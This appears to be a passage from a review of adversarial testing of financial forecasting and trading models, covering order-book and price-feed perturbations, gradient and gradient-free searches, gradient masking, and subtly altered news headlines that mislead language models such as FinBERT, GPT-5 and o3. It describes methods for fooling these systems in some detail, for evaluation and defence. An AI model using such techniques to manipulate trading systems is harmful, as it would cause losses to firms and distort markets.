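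*SAMLAF* (Apruzzese and Rizvani, 2026) is a summary of a project in which researchers built a system that forecasts next-day prices for 38 shares. The system earned 25% in a simulation of 666 days. The researchers then altered the data for one share on one day, and repeated the test for every day of the simulation. More than 60% of these changes lowered the system's returns. In one example, the forecast barely changed, but the system made a different trade, which affected all its later decisions. It still made a profit, so its owners would have had little reason to suspect anything.

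Because the result covers every possible day, it estimates what an adversary who picks the day blindly could expect, which is less than the worst case. The result is also weaker than it sounds, because about half of the perturbations would lower returns anyway if a disturbance to a long chain of trades were as likely to help as to hurt. The study is stronger evidence that small data errors can harm the system than that an attacker could reliably do so. The system makes at most one decision per share per day, so a person would have time to check its orders, which would not be true of a time-critical model.

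### Measuring the budget

Six different measures can limit the size of a perturbation. Recall the invented book with 2,000 waiting shares, to which a trader adds an offer of 500 shares at $10.03. The order has these sizes, if the size-weighted average price usually moves by 0.05% in a minute:

| Measure | Size of the order |
|---|---|
| Capital required | $5,015 |
| Realised cost | $0 if nobody buys the shares |
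| Size relative to the book | 25% |
| Change in percent of the price | 0.057% |
| Change relative to volatility | 1.1 typical one-minute moves |
| Number of points changed | 1 order, but up to 6,000 model inputs |

Realised cost is the change in the value of the trader's cash and shares over the minute. Goldblum and colleagues found that it averaged less than $1, excluding fees, because few orders fill within a minute and prices fall about as often as they rise. A limit on realised cost would exclude almost nothing, so they limited the capital required, which is the total value of all the orders. Individual losses can be much larger than the average. If buyers took all 500 shares and the price then rose to $10.10, the trader would be $35 worse off.

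An order's size relative to the book matters for detection, since an order that makes up a quarter of the book is conspicuous. When Goldblum and colleagues added a penalty on relative size to their search, one prepared pattern shrank from 3.8% of the book to 0.9%. The smaller pattern still misled the model on 123 inputs, down from 157.

Nehemya and colleagues limited changes to price records to about 0.02% of the price. They used a percentage because a one-dollar change is small for a $2,000 share and large for a penny stock. The changes averaged 26.6 cents for shares that cost about $1,100 and 3.6 cents for shares that cost about $141. A uniform limit of 3.6 cents would have been about seven times tighter for the expensive shares. A percentage limit fails for low-priced shares. For a $9 share, 0.02% is less than a fifth of a cent, but US exchanges quote such shares in whole cents.

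A fixed percentage also ignores how much a price normally moves, so the same change may be hard to notice in a volatile minute and obvious in a quiet one. In *Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models*, Gallagher, Pitropakis and colleagues (2022) attacked a model that reads 30 daily price changes of Google shares. According to Zeng and colleagues, Gallagher's team matched the size of its perturbations to typical daily volatility. This limits the perturbation on each day but not the sum, so an evaluator should limit both. For example, raising each of the 30 daily changes by $1 makes the implied final price $30 too high.

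The number of changed inputs can also differ from the number of changed prices. Gallagher and colleagues' "Single Value" attack alters one entry in a series of price changes, which shifts every later price by the same amount. A single wrong price in the middle of the window would instead alter two entries in opposite directions. To imitate one faulty record, an evaluator therefore has to alter the price and recompute the model's inputs.

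### Why limits from image recognition fit badly

Researchers who attack image classifiers often let the adversary change every pixel by up to a fixed amount. This is reasonable for photographs because all pixels share one scale, anyone with the file can change them independently, and small changes don't alter what the photograph shows.

A payment record may contain both a dollar amount and a yes-or-no indicator. A change of 1 is negligible for the amount but reverses the indicator, so Pandey and colleagues (2023), whose work Zeng and colleagues review, prefer to count altered features. Entries also depend on one another. The highest price in a minute cannot be lower than the closing price, and an order that remains in the book changes every later snapshot. Company accounts have to balance, so Raff and colleagues (2025), also covered in the review, kept their manipulated financial reports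 consistent with accounting rules.

An adversary who changes the input x may also change the correct answer. The formula for worst-case error keeps the outcome y fixed while the adversary alters x. That holds for a corrupted feed, at least until the misled system starts to trade, because the corruption does not affect the market. An order in the real book, however, may prompt other traders to react and so change the price that the model is meant to forecast.

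Limits on changes to images are also meant to keep those changes too small for a person to notice, but people seldom look at the 6,000 averages that a trading model reads. The Ford trader instead has to worry about the exchange's surveillance and the cost of filled orders, and an intruder in a data feed has to worry about automatic filters.

### The same type of model on Ford and Nvidia

Goldblum and colleagues trained the same types of model on Ford and Nvidia shares and attacked both with the same capital limit. The results for the simpler neural network were very different:

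| | Ford | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate share price in 2019 | $9 | $180 |
| Shares that $100,000 could buy | 11,111 | 555 |
| Accuracy on unaltered data | 36.6% | 35.7% |
| Accuracy under attack | 7.2% | 27.6% |
| Average capital in effective attacks | $24,055 | $49,556 |
| Average size relative to the book | 0.4% | 2.4% |

The attack lowered the Nvidia model's accuracy by only 8.1 points. The linear model and the LSTM also lost far less accuracy on Nvidia, and the LSTM lost 1.6 points. A firm that tested these models only on Nvidia might have considered them fairly safe.

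The researchers attribute the difference to the whole-share rule. Their search produced fractional numbers of shares, which they rounded so that any amount of at least a twentieth of a share became at least one full share. The search could place shares at 20 price levels in each of 6,000 snapshots, or 120,000 positions. With $100,000, the adversary could put one share in 11,111 of those positions for Ford but only 555 for Nvidia.

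Nvidia's trading volume was about a fifth of Ford's. Adding one share at price p to a book of N shares moves the size-weighted average by (p − average) / (N + 1), so in a thin book even a one-share order moves it by a relatively large amount. Rounding to whole shares then distorts a carefully balanced pattern of orders, and each added share costs twenty times as much as it does for Ford.

This does not show that the Nvidia models were robust. The search used fractional order sizes and rounded them to whole shares, which suits a low-priced share with a deep order book. A search that tried whole-share orders directly might have found more damaging patterns, so the feasible set may have contained more attacks than it appeared to. The protection also depends on the share price. A ten-for-one split turns a $180 share into ten $18 shares, so a single-share order costs a tenth as much, although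 neither the company nor the model has changed.

Nehemya and colleagues argue that attacks through orders work only on shares with low trading volume, because the order book of a heavily traded share can change completely before the adversary's orders are in place. Goldblum and colleagues' simulation does not test this objection, because it adds each order at its planned hundredth of a second. A real trader may therefore be able to make finer and cheaper changes in heavily traded shares, but have less time to make them. An evaluator needs to test each asset separately, with realistic delays.

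### The goal

The adversary's goal determines which errors count. The Ford trader wants the model to forecast "down" at a chosen moment, perhaps to buy from the firm that sells on that forecast, so a wrong "no change" is useless. The adversary in Rizvani and colleagues' study of headlines wants the victim to earn less than it otherwise would.

Misleading the model is not enough for the adversary to profit. *Fake News, Real Crashes* reports that the adversary can choose the direction of the victim's trades, but that the result of a single forced trade depends mostly on market noise. A longer campaign produces a predictable stream of trades. To profit from it, the adversary would have to trade ahead of the victim or take the other side, which requires a brokerage account and more than $3 in capital.

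An adversary who wants to do damage faces a different limit from one who wants to profit. Hofweber and colleagues consider a state or large company that tries to trigger a market sell-off even though it expects to lose money on its trades. A test that excludes every unprofitable perturbation would miss this adversary, even if it describes the Ford trader well.

### Are the assumptions realistic?

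In their study of news headlines, Rizvani and colleagues criticise most earlier work on attacks in finance for assuming that the attacker knows the model's parameters, controls its training data or can influence long stretches of market history. Trading firms guard their systems closely, so an outsider would struggle to do any of these. Rizvani and colleagues also direct this criticism at Goldblum and colleagues, but it fits only that paper's first experiments, not the later ones that use patterns prepared in advance.

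The criticism draws on a review of about 7,000 papers from 2013 to 2023, only six of which dealt with manipulating automated trading systems. Apruzzese and Rizvani's project summary counts five. Rizvani and colleagues then examined 2,169 more papers from security conferences and 23,038 from conferences on machine learning and language processing, and found no others. These searches show that academics have neglected the subject, but they don't show how banks and trading firms test their own models, since firms seldom publish such work.

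According to the project summary, the earlier papers also did not disclose their code and measured the effect on the model instead of on the whole trading system. Nehemya and colleagues did publish their code, however. The complaint about measurement is more serious because, as the ephemeral perturbations showed, a forecast that barely changes can still alter a system's returns.

Rizvani and colleagues surveyed finance professionals in September 2025 to check their assumptions. Of the 83 people they invited, 27 responded, mostly from asset managers and hedge funds. Nine considered it very realistic that manipulated news could mislead an AI system into a wrong trade, 15 considered it somewhat realistic, two called it unrealistic, and one was unsure. Nineteen said it was at least somewhat common for firms in their industry to use AI to trade on news or judge its tone.

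These answers support the general concern more than the specific threat model. The question covered manipulated news in general, not specifically a hidden change to headlines on a single day, and the survey did not test the assumptions behind order-book or data-feed attacks. The researchers chose whom to approach, and people who worry about manipulation may have been more willing to reply. Even a random sample of 27 would leave a margin of error of more than ten percentage points either way. The authors decline to generalise from the survey.

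Sixteen respondents said that data providers such as Bloomberg or Refinitiv prepare the news for trading models, which complicates Rizvani and colleagues' scenario. The researchers think tampering inside a provider is very unlikely, so for these firms an altered headline would usually have to enter earlier and survive the provider's processing. They do not know whether providers clean the text.

Evaluators can report the worst-case error for a series of nested feasible sets, from a single altered record to full knowledge of the model. If the error is low for an outsider but high for someone who knows the parameters, the firm's protection depends on keeping its model secret.

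## Searching for the worst case in price and order-book data

After fixing the feasible set, an evaluator searches it for the perturbation that most harms the model's forecast. The evaluator takes a recorded minute of prices or orders, alters it within the limits, runs the model on the altered version and compares the forecast with what happened next, all without sending an order to an exchange. Most of the search methods evaluators use come from image recognition and improve a perturbation step by step.

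### Following the slope of the loss

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations, so software can work out how fast the loss would change if one input number increased slightly. The gradient, ∇L, lists this rate for every input. Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters to lower the loss. In a white-box search, the evaluator keeps the parameters fixed and uses the gradient to adjust the input so that the loss rises.

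The simplest search takes a single step. It moves every input by the full limit ε in the direction that raises the loss:

δ = ε · sign(∇L(f(x), y))

The sign function returns +1 for a positive rate, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. With a limit of two cents, each price with a nonzero rate goes up or down by two cents. For a linear model that chooses between two answers, this step finds the worst perturbation exactly. Gallagher and colleagues used it in 2022 on their neural network for price series and reported a significant loss of accuracy.

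In a neural network, the gradient changes as the input changes, so one large step can overshoot. Suppose the loss depends on a single change δ between −1 and 1 and equals 1 − (δ − 0.4)². With no change, the loss is 0.84 and the gradient is positive. The single step goes to δ = 1, where the loss is only 0.64, so the search has made the forecast better. Taking steps of 0.2 and recomputing the gradient each time would have led to 0.2 and then to 0.4, where the loss reaches its maximum of 1.

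The repeated search does this with a step size α smaller than ε:

δ ← project(δ + α · sign(∇L(f(x + δ), y)))

Projection moves a perturbation that has left the feasible set back to the nearest point in the set. If the limit applies to each price separately, a change of 4 cents under a 3-cent limit becomes 3 cents. If the limit applies to the overall size, projection scales all the changes down by the same factor. For example, changes of 3 and 4 cents have an overall size of √(3² + 4²) = 5 cents, so under a limit of 2.5 cents they become 1.5 and 2 cents.

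A repeated search can still stop at a small local peak of the loss. One remedy is to start from a random point in the feasible set, as projected gradient descent does. Another is momentum, which keeps part of the direction of earlier steps.

An evaluator can also look for the smallest perturbation that changes the forecast. Zeng and colleagues describe robustness as the distance from an input to the point where the model's answer changes. For order-book models, this means measuring the least money needed to change a forecast, rather than the number of forecasts that $100,000 can change.

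### Searching without the parameters

An evaluator who can only run the model can estimate the gradient from its outputs. This means raising one input by a small amount h, lowering it by the same amount, and comparing the losses:

rate for input i ≈ [L(input i raised by h) − L(input i lowered by h)] / 2h

Estimating the gradient by finite differences takes two runs of the model for each input, or 12,000 runs per step for a model that reads 6,000 prices. Another method uses less computation because it doesn't estimate the gradient. The evaluator adds a small change of some preset shape to the prices and keeps it if the loss rises. If the loss doesn't rise, the evaluator tries the opposite change, keeps that only if it raises the loss, and then moves on to the next shape.

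Another option is transfer, in which the evaluator trains a substitute model on similar data, runs a white-box search on it, and applies the resulting perturbation to the real model. This works to the extent that the two models have the same weaknesses.

### One pattern for many inputs

The searches described so far fit a new perturbation to each input. For a universal perturbation, the evaluator instead looks for one δ that does the most damage on average over N recorded inputs:

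max over δ in S of (1/N) · Σ L(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

In a targeted search, the evaluator picks an answer to steer the model toward, such as "down", and minimizes the loss for that answer. This doesn't require knowing what the price did next. The evaluator then has to test the resulting pattern on inputs not used in the search.

Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026), in *INTARG*, developed a search that works as the data arrive and stores only a limited history, which places it between using a fixed pattern and fitting one to the whole input. It perturbs a time step only when the model is confident and the expected error is largest. It raised the forecasting error by a factor of up to 2.42 while altering fewer than 10% of the time steps.

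### Chosen and random orders in Nasdaq data

Goldblum and colleagues ran the most detailed published search on order-book data. They used Nasdaq records for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from the first hour of each trading day in September and October 2019. For each stock, they trained a linear model, an LSTM with three layers of 100 units, and a simpler neural network with four layers of 8,000 units. All three models took one minute of size-weighted average prices as input.

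The search adjusts a list of orders a, and the model sees their effect on the average price. Software first works out how long each order would stay in the book and adds its shares to the recorded snapshots. It then recomputes the averages and runs the model. The researchers built this simulation so that a gradient can pass back through every stage, which commercial backtesting software does not allow. Each step is

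a ← a + α · ∇L(f(SWA(x + p(a))), y)

where p(a) stands for the shares that the orders add to each snapshot. The step size α is random, because a limit on capital offers no natural random starting point. It offers no unique projection either, so the search simply stops when the forecast becomes wrong or the orders exceed $100,000. It takes at most 200 steps.

For comparison, the researchers also placed random orders worth more than $2 million. The table shows the accuracy in percent, and the last column gives the average value of the chosen orders where they worked:

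| Share and model | Unaltered data | Random orders | Chosen orders | Value of chosen orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, linear | 34.7 | 34.4 | 16.7 | $26,808 |
| Ford, simpler network | 36.6 | 33.1 | 7.2 | $24,055 |
| Ford, LSTM | 36.4 | 35.5 | 21.8 | $10,340 |
| General Electric, linear | 36.4 | 35.0 | 19.5 | $34,513 |
| General Electric, simpler network | 36.9 | 33.7 | 9.9 | $23,853 |
| General Electric, LSTM | 35.7 | 33.0 | 20.6 | $12,580 |

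The table omits the Nvidia models, which the search affected much less.

Chosen orders worth about 1% as much as the random ones did far more damage. On Ford, they reversed four out of five of the simpler network's correct forecasts. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the models are robust to noise but not to cleverly placed orders. The random orders lowered the models' accuracy by at most 3.4 points, but they removed the simpler network's entire 3.2-point lead over guessing on Ford. Either kind of order would make that model useless to a trader, although only the chosen orders pushed it far below chance.

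Accuracy could fall to 7.2% only because the search used the correct labels. If an adversary without those labels could change every forecast, and each one switched at random to one of the other two classes, all the correct forecasts (36.6%) would become wrong, but half of the wrong ones would become right, giving an accuracy of 31.7%. The 7.2% therefore shows how easily the model's forecasts can be changed, but not how much an outsider could lower its accuracy.

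The researchers then tested universal patterns on new Ford data. They had computed the patterns from training data, with a penalty on order size relative to the book. They counted a pattern as misleading a model when the model had classified the input correctly, the correct class was not the target, and the pattern changed the forecast to the target.

| Model tested | Misled by pattern from linear model | Misled by pattern from simpler network |
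|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Simpler network | 23.8% | 36.1% |
| LSTM | 31.2% | 40.5% |

These patterns averaged about 1% of the shares in the book. The pattern from the linear model did the least damage to the linear model, so a substitute model can reveal weaknesses that are more severe in another model than in itself. The patterns also helped to explain the models' behaviour, because they created brief peaks and dips in the average price, after which the models forecast a return to the earlier level. A developer can learn from this that the model relies on prices reverting, which is useful even if nobody attacks it.

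### Price records altered by 0.02%

Nehemya and colleagues searched for patterns of small changes to one-minute price records that would make models forecast "increase". Their search starts with no change and works through batches of recorded samples. If too few forecasts in a batch are "increase", it finds the smallest extra change that produces the required proportion, adds this to the pattern, and shrinks the pattern if it exceeds the size limit. The researchers repeated this for three types of neural network and several stocks, and kept the average change at about 0.02% of the price.

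For the shares of five large companies, the patterns made the models forecast "increase" for more than 92% of the test samples. Random changes of the same size changed this percentage by no more than two percentage points on average.

The 92% should not be compared with zero. The researchers built each test set from equal numbers of rises and falls, so a model with no bias toward either answer forecasts "increase" about half the time without interference. Their results for three groups of shares, sorted by price, support this figure:

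| Share price | Forecast "increase" with pattern | Forecasts changed by pattern | Forecasts changed by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $1,100 | 91.4% | 41.4% | 15.6% |
| About $545 | 89.6% | 39.6% | 16.0% |
| About $141 | 93.9% | 43.9% | 18.1% |

The last two columns must count forecasts that changed, although the paper describes them as the share of samples misclassified. The models get about a third of unaltered samples wrong, and noise would hardly halve that error rate. In every row, the share of "increase" forecasts minus the share of forecasts changed by the pattern is 50%, which means that almost every change went toward "increase". The patterns changed about 80% to 88% of the forecasts that were not already "increase".

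Accuracy would understate this result because it doesn't measure the adversary's control over the direction of the forecast. A model that always forecasts "increase" is right half the time on balanced data, so the patterns lowered accuracy from about 67% to somewhere near 50%.

The noise columns also weaken the claim that equal-sized noise had little effect. Noise changed about one forecast in six, but the overall share of "increase" forecasts stayed almost the same because roughly as many changed up as down. A firm would still want to know that an error of 0.02% in its data feed reverses one trade in six.

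The patterns worked best in the first test week and gradually weakened. The exception was the week of February 2–8, 2018, when markets fell sharply and the patterns did worse than in any other week. The researchers suggest that patterns fitted to normal conditions struggle to produce forecasts of a rise during a crash.

On IBM and Apple shares, patterns built on one of the three types of network made the other two forecast "increase" for 93% to 95% of samples. Nehemya and colleagues say this is probably because the models shared the code that prepares the data. They also trained the models on the same data, so transfer to a model built by someone else could be much weaker. Zeng and colleagues still list generalization across models as an open question in 2026.

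### Newer forecasting models

Most models in these early studies classified price moves after training on one or a few months of data. Later studies tested larger models that forecast a series of future values, often after training on data from many fields. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues searched for damaging inputs to six of these larger models. They ran projected gradient descent for 300 steps on the four models that allow it and used gradient-free methods on all six.

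TimesFM was one of the most accurate of the six models on unaltered data, but the gradient search raised its error by 15 to 49 times the original error, depending on the dataset. For UniTS, the increase was between 0.06 and 1.5 times the original error. Data points close to the start of the forecast were the most sensitive, and models became more vulnerable when they were given more history. When an attack could alter half the inputs, extending the history from 128 to 512 points increased the resulting error more than sevenfold.

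The eight datasets covered subjects such as road traffic, electricity, weather and births, and none was financial. The budget would also need changing for prices, because the study limits each change to a multiple of the input's variance, which makes the size of the allowed change depend on the units. For a price with a standard deviation of ten cents, the variance is 0.01 in dollars and 100 in cents, so a multiple of 1 would allow a change of one cent if the data were in dollars but one dollar if they were in cents.

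Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, did include financial data, in the form of daily exchange rates for eight currencies. Some of their forecasters were general language models, such as GPT-4, that receive past values as text and continue the series. Others were built for forecasting. Each read 96 past values and forecast the next 48. The researchers could only query the models, and they limited the change to 2% of the average value in the dataset. These are some of the mean squared errors on exchange rates:

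| Model | Unaltered data | Random noise | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.040 | 0.046 | 0.068 |
| TimeGPT | 0.256 | 0.329 | 0.578 |
| iTransformer | 0.034 | 0.044 | 0.049 |
| TimesNet | 0.056 | 0.065 | 0.062 |

The search raised GPT-4's error by 70% and more than doubled that of TimeGPT, a model trained from scratch on time series. But its budget was about 2%, a hundred times the 0.02% used by Nehemya and colleagues, and a 2% move in a day is large for a major currency. The forecasts were also made 48 days ahead, which leaves a person enough time to check them. The results are therefore evidence of how reliable language models are as forecasters, not of how vulnerable fast trading is to attack.

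Liu and colleagues conclude that language models are generally less robust than the smaller iTransformer and TimesNet, but their search is too weak to settle this. It adds a small random change to the input, measures whether the forecast moves closer to a chosen sequence of random values, and uses the result to set the direction of the perturbation. If the search draws only one random change, as the formula suggests, it just chooses between a random pattern and its opposite. TimesNet did better under this search than under plain noise, so the search cannot have come close to TimesNet's worst case. An evaluator could run a full gradient search on the smaller models, whose parameters are available, and might find much larger errors.

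The choice of loss matters as well. Luszczynski (2025), in *Targeted Manipulation*, trained one network on ten years of daily prices for companies in the S&P 500 index of US shares. It read 100 days and forecast the next 20. He compared searches that maximize the error with searches that change the slope of the forecast, since a trader who buys on a rising trend cares more about the slope. To steepen an upward trend, the search minimizes

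loss = c · e^(−d·m)

where m is the slope of the forecast, and c and d are positive constants. The loss shrinks as the forecast rises more steeply. In the simplest version, m is the slope between the first and last points of the forecast. The changes were at most 2% of each share's median price:

| Search | Average error | Slope between first and last points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.15 | 0.034 |
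| Single step, maximum error | 2.57 | 0.032 |
| Repeated steps, maximum error | 3.38 | 0.035 |
| Repeated steps, steeper slope | 2.26 | 0.068 |

The search for maximum error raised the average error by 57% and left the slope almost unchanged. The slope search doubled the slope but raised the average error by only 5%, so an evaluator who reported only average error would have judged it almost harmless. Over the 200 days of forecasts that Luszczynski joined, the doubled slope would turn a predicted gain of about $7 per share into one of about $13.50.

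The study used daily data and a single type of model, and it assumed full knowledge of the model's parameters. However, its slope search does not require future prices, because the loss depends only on the forecast.

### How a weak search makes a model look robust

Gradient masking occurs when the gradient gives the search little guidance. A clear example is a model that rounds every price to the nearest cent before using it. A tiny change to a price usually leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the search never takes a step. The evaluator would report that no perturbation works, even though moving one price by a cent might reverse the forecast.

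The LSTM tested by Goldblum and colleagues held up best under direct search, but patterns prepared on substitute models misled it more often than they misled any other model, whichever substitute was used. A developer who had chosen a model by direct search alone would have picked the one most vulnerable to an outsider.

The amounts of money also point to gradient masking. The orders that misled the LSTM cost $10,340 on average, about a tenth of the capital limit, so the search seems to have stalled on the other inputs before reaching the limit. The transferred patterns were larger, at 0.8% of the book. Against the simpler network, orders worth about $24,000 made up 0.4% of the book, so the transferred patterns would have required very roughly $50,000. This estimate suggests that the direct search missed damaging orders that were within the limit.

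It is uncertain how much more vulnerable the LSTM is. In one example, Goldblum and colleagues counted 341 correctly classified inputs. With samples of that size, the gap between the LSTM's 40.5% and the simpler network's 36.1% is slightly more than one standard error. The evidence that the LSTM is not the most robust model is much stronger than the evidence that it is the least robust.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar sign of masking in TimeMoE, a model that sends each input through a few of its many subnetworks. The gradient search raised its error by 4% to 81%. The search that tries changes and keeps the useful ones raised it by 37% to 160%, and did more damage on all eight datasets. The weaker result for the gradient search reflects a failure of the method, because an adversary who knows the parameters can do anything that an adversary without them can do. The researchers suggest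 that the mechanism that selects the subnetworks disrupts the gradient. Two of their other models convert inputs into discrete categories, which rules out a standard gradient search. The study tested those two only with the less informed searches, so their scores may overstate their robustness.

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, a 2026 study of another type of forecasting network, reports the largest gap. On data about daily US births, the average error was 379.1 without interference. Projected gradient descent raised it only to 379.5, while a search that needed no knowledge of the forecaster raised it to 922.4. Tested with projected gradient descent alone, the model would have seemed almost perfectly robust.

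### Checks that make a search credible

Before trusting a good robustness result, an evaluator can test the search by comparing it with random noise of the same size. The search should do clearly more damage than the noise. The search used by Liu and colleagues failed this check on TimesNet. Noise with a much larger budget, such as the $2 million of random orders, is harder to beat, but it doesn't show how the model responds to ordinary errors of the size under test.

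In *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026), a single step raised the mean squared error on one electricity dataset by 6.1% on average, while ten steps from a random start raised it by only 4.6%, even though a longer search should never do less damage. The step size is probably the reason. Each of the ten steps was a tenth of the limit, so together they can carry a change from zero exactly to the limit, but not from a random point on the wrong side of zero. If the gradient keeps its direction, a random start ends up at three quarters of the limit on average. Across the three datasets, the search with a random start did 61% to 73% as much damage as the same search started at zero. Larger or additional steps would have removed this disadvantage.

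The evaluator should also raise the perturbation budget until the model fails. If robust accuracy levels off well above zero, the search is stuck. A combined search should include a gradient search, a gradient-free search and patterns from several substitute models, since each misses different failures.

The altered data must also be a single possible history. Successive inputs overlap, and a search that treats each forecast separately may raise a price in one input and lower the same price in the next. Su and colleagues required the same change to a given moment wherever it appeared. Their search adds up the gradients from all the inputs that contain the moment:

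gₜ = Σ over inputs containing t of ∇L for the value at t

They then repeated small steps with momentum, under a limit of 10% of each value. The comparison covered four models on data about electricity and road traffic:

| Dataset | Single step | Summed gradients | Summed gradients, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformers | 6.1% | 10.9% | 6.5% |
| Electricity consumption | 8.0% | 25.7% | 8.0% |
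| Road traffic | 3.1% | 9.5% | 2.1% |

The figures are average increases in mean squared error. To make the single-step search obey the rule, the researchers picked one of its conflicting changes at random for each moment, which weakened it and accounts for part of its disadvantage. Ignoring the rule would overstate the danger by counting impossible data, while adapting an old search carelessly would understate it. The last column, where the search ran on one model and the test on the other three, shows how much of the damage can disappear when the changes are applied to other models.

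In an order-book search, the evaluator should round altered orders to whole shares, put them back into the book, recompute the model's inputs, and count an error only if the forecast is still wrong. The test data should include both volatile and calm weeks. The evaluator should report the number of steps, model runs and random starts, the accuracy on unaltered data, and the number of inputs tested, so that others can repeat the search with more effort and check whether the model is still robust.

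## Testing models that read news or trade as agents

Many trading systems also read news, increasingly with language models (neural networks trained to process and write text). A language model can match a headline to the company it concerns, or score the headline's tone, usually from −1 for very bad news to +1 for very good news. It can also act as an agent that reads prices, news and its own account and chooses trades.

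A system can easily match a headline to the wrong company. When Rizvani and colleagues searched a news service for Microsoft, one result was a headline about a 13% jump in Nvidia's shares, from an article that mentioned that Microsoft had fallen. A system that matched this headline to Microsoft would have wrongly recorded good news for the company.

### Searching through words

A language model breaks text into short pieces and converts each piece into a list of numbers. An evaluator can compute a gradient with respect to these numbers, but a small step along it usually ends at numbers that match no word. The evaluator therefore has to choose among whole words, and the number of combinations grows quickly as more words are changed. If each word of a 20-word headline has 50 possible substitutes, there are 1,000 ways to change one word and 475,000 ways to change two.

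One solution is to search over the numbers first and then turn the result into fluent text. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models*, and proved that an attacker using real words can do no better than one free to choose any numbers. Their method succeeded in 93.4% of attacks on financial language models such as FinBERT, which scores the tone of financial text.

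Companies that sell access to a language model often return only its answer, so an outside evaluator has no gradient. If the answer also varies when the evaluator repeats the question, one changed answer proves little, and the evaluator has to compare how often each answer occurs with and without the altered text.

Text also has no natural unit for the budget. Changes to a price can be limited to 0.02% of its value, but sentences have no equivalent measure, and replacing "rose" with "fell" reverses the meaning by changing one word. Researchers instead limit the number of altered words, headlines or posts, and often require that a human reader notice no difference in meaning.

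A 2022 study by Yong Xie and colleagues may have been the first to probe financial models that rely on social media, according to IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet*. Their software picked the tweet that seemed easiest to exploit, found the word most likely to change the forecast, and reposted the tweet with a word of similar meaning in its place. Over two years, a simulated portfolio of $10,000 fell to $7,000 without the attack and to $3,800 with it.

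The three forecasting models came from universities, and the researchers thought trading firms probably did not use them directly. The portfolio also lost 30% before anyone altered the news, so its owner would already have had reason to abandon the models. A stronger test needs a system that makes money on unaltered news.

### One day of altered headlines

Rizvani and colleagues built such a system, which trades ten large US shares once a day. It combines an LSTM's price forecast with the tone of daily headlines, which FinBERT scores and the system averages over seven days. Its orders go out when the market next opens. In a simulation from February 2024 to April 2025, starting with $1 million, the system earned 19.2% over the 14 months after trading costs, while a version that ignored the news earned 7.9%.

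The researchers then altered the headlines about one share on one day, in ways a reader would not see. One alteration stopped the software from recognising the company's name, and the other made the headline's tone seem negative. They reran the whole simulation for every combination of share, day and alteration, about 8,000 runs in all.

| | Company not recognised | Tone made negative |
|---|---|---|
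| Headlines on which the model failed | 99.1% | 65.6% |
| Average change in 14-month return | −3.7 points | −3.2 points |
| Largest loss of return | −17.7 points | −17.7 points |

The 65.6% figure includes only headlines whose tone switched between positive and negative, so it leaves out negative headlines that the model scored as even more negative. On one day with nine Nvidia headlines, seven switched and the other two, already negative, became more negative.

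An average loss of 3.7 points is surprisingly large. News added 11.3 points to the return over the whole period, and altering one share's headlines on one day erased about a third of that. Those headlines alone cannot have added so much. Rizvani and colleagues explain that a changed trade alters how much money is available and so affects every later trade.

The largest loss came from altering the Tesla headlines of 28 February 2024, early in the simulation. Preventing the software from recognising Nvidia the next day would have raised the return by 4.6 points. The opposite results on neighbouring days suggest that the outcome depends heavily on chance in the later trades. An adversary who picks the day blindly could expect the average result. The 17.7-point loss is the worst case over all shares and days, but only for these two alterations, because the researchers did not search for more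 damaging wording.

Of the alterations that made the tone negative, 77.3% lowered the return. This is better evidence of a real effect than the 60% in the researchers' earlier project with altered prices, but the runs are not independent because they all use the same 14 months of market data.

An unrecognised headline has much the same effect as a missing one, so a news feed that loses one company's headlines for a day could cost the system's owner about as much as an attack that makes them unrecognisable. Evaluators could check this by deleting headlines at random, which would also show how much of the loss comes from the system's sensitivity to any gap in its data.

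Even in the worst case, the system made a profit of about 1.5%. Its owner might notice nothing wrong, because the owner sees only the actual return, not what the system would have earned on unaltered headlines. A person reading the headlines would have seen nothing unusual either.

### The same alterations on other models

The researchers replaced FinBERT with nine other language models and applied the same alterations without adapting them. These are some of the results for the alteration that hides the company's name:

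| Model | Headlines matched before | Headlines matched after | Return without attack | Average size of change | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinBERT | 90.0% | 0.9% | 19.2% | 4.5 points | 17.7 points |
| FinLLaMA | 90.9% | 11.2% | 19.5% | 3.9 points | 16.0 points |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 91.3% | 12.1% | 15.2% | 3.8 points | 15.0 points |
| GPT-5 | 94.5% | 50.0% | 15.8% | 2.0 points | 7.0 points |
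| o3 | 96.7% | 88.4% | 16.8% | 0.5 points | 2.0 points |

The average counts gains and losses alike, so it is larger than FinBERT's average loss of 3.7 points. FinBERT and FinLLaMA, which specialise in finance, were among the most vulnerable models. OpenAI's o3 often recognised the altered characters and corrected them. The more expensive o3 Pro matched only 46% of the altered headlines, so developers cannot assume that a higher price means a more robust model.

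Making the tone negative reversed o3's score on 40% of headlines, and o3 became more confident in its answers. A firm that watches for low confidence would therefore miss these errors. For Gemini Pro 1.5, the largest loss from this alteration was 15.4 points, slightly more than the system's entire return.

A firm that switched from FinBERT to o3 would give up 2.4 points of return on unaltered news but save about 3.2 points, on average, if someone altered one day's headlines. The switch is worthwhile if the chance of one such attack in 14 months exceeds roughly three quarters, and this threshold is lower if attacks repeat. This estimate is rough because the difference in ordinary returns comes from a single period and could partly be luck.

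### Agents that act on false reports

An agent also decides what to do about the news, and people already let agents trade with real money. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, cite a report by the broker Robinhood that agents were trading in more than 150,000 accounts by September 2026. They found that TradingAgents, a widely copied design, took more than 240 seconds per decision. That is far slower than a price-forecasting model, but an agent's order can still go out before anyone has reviewed it.

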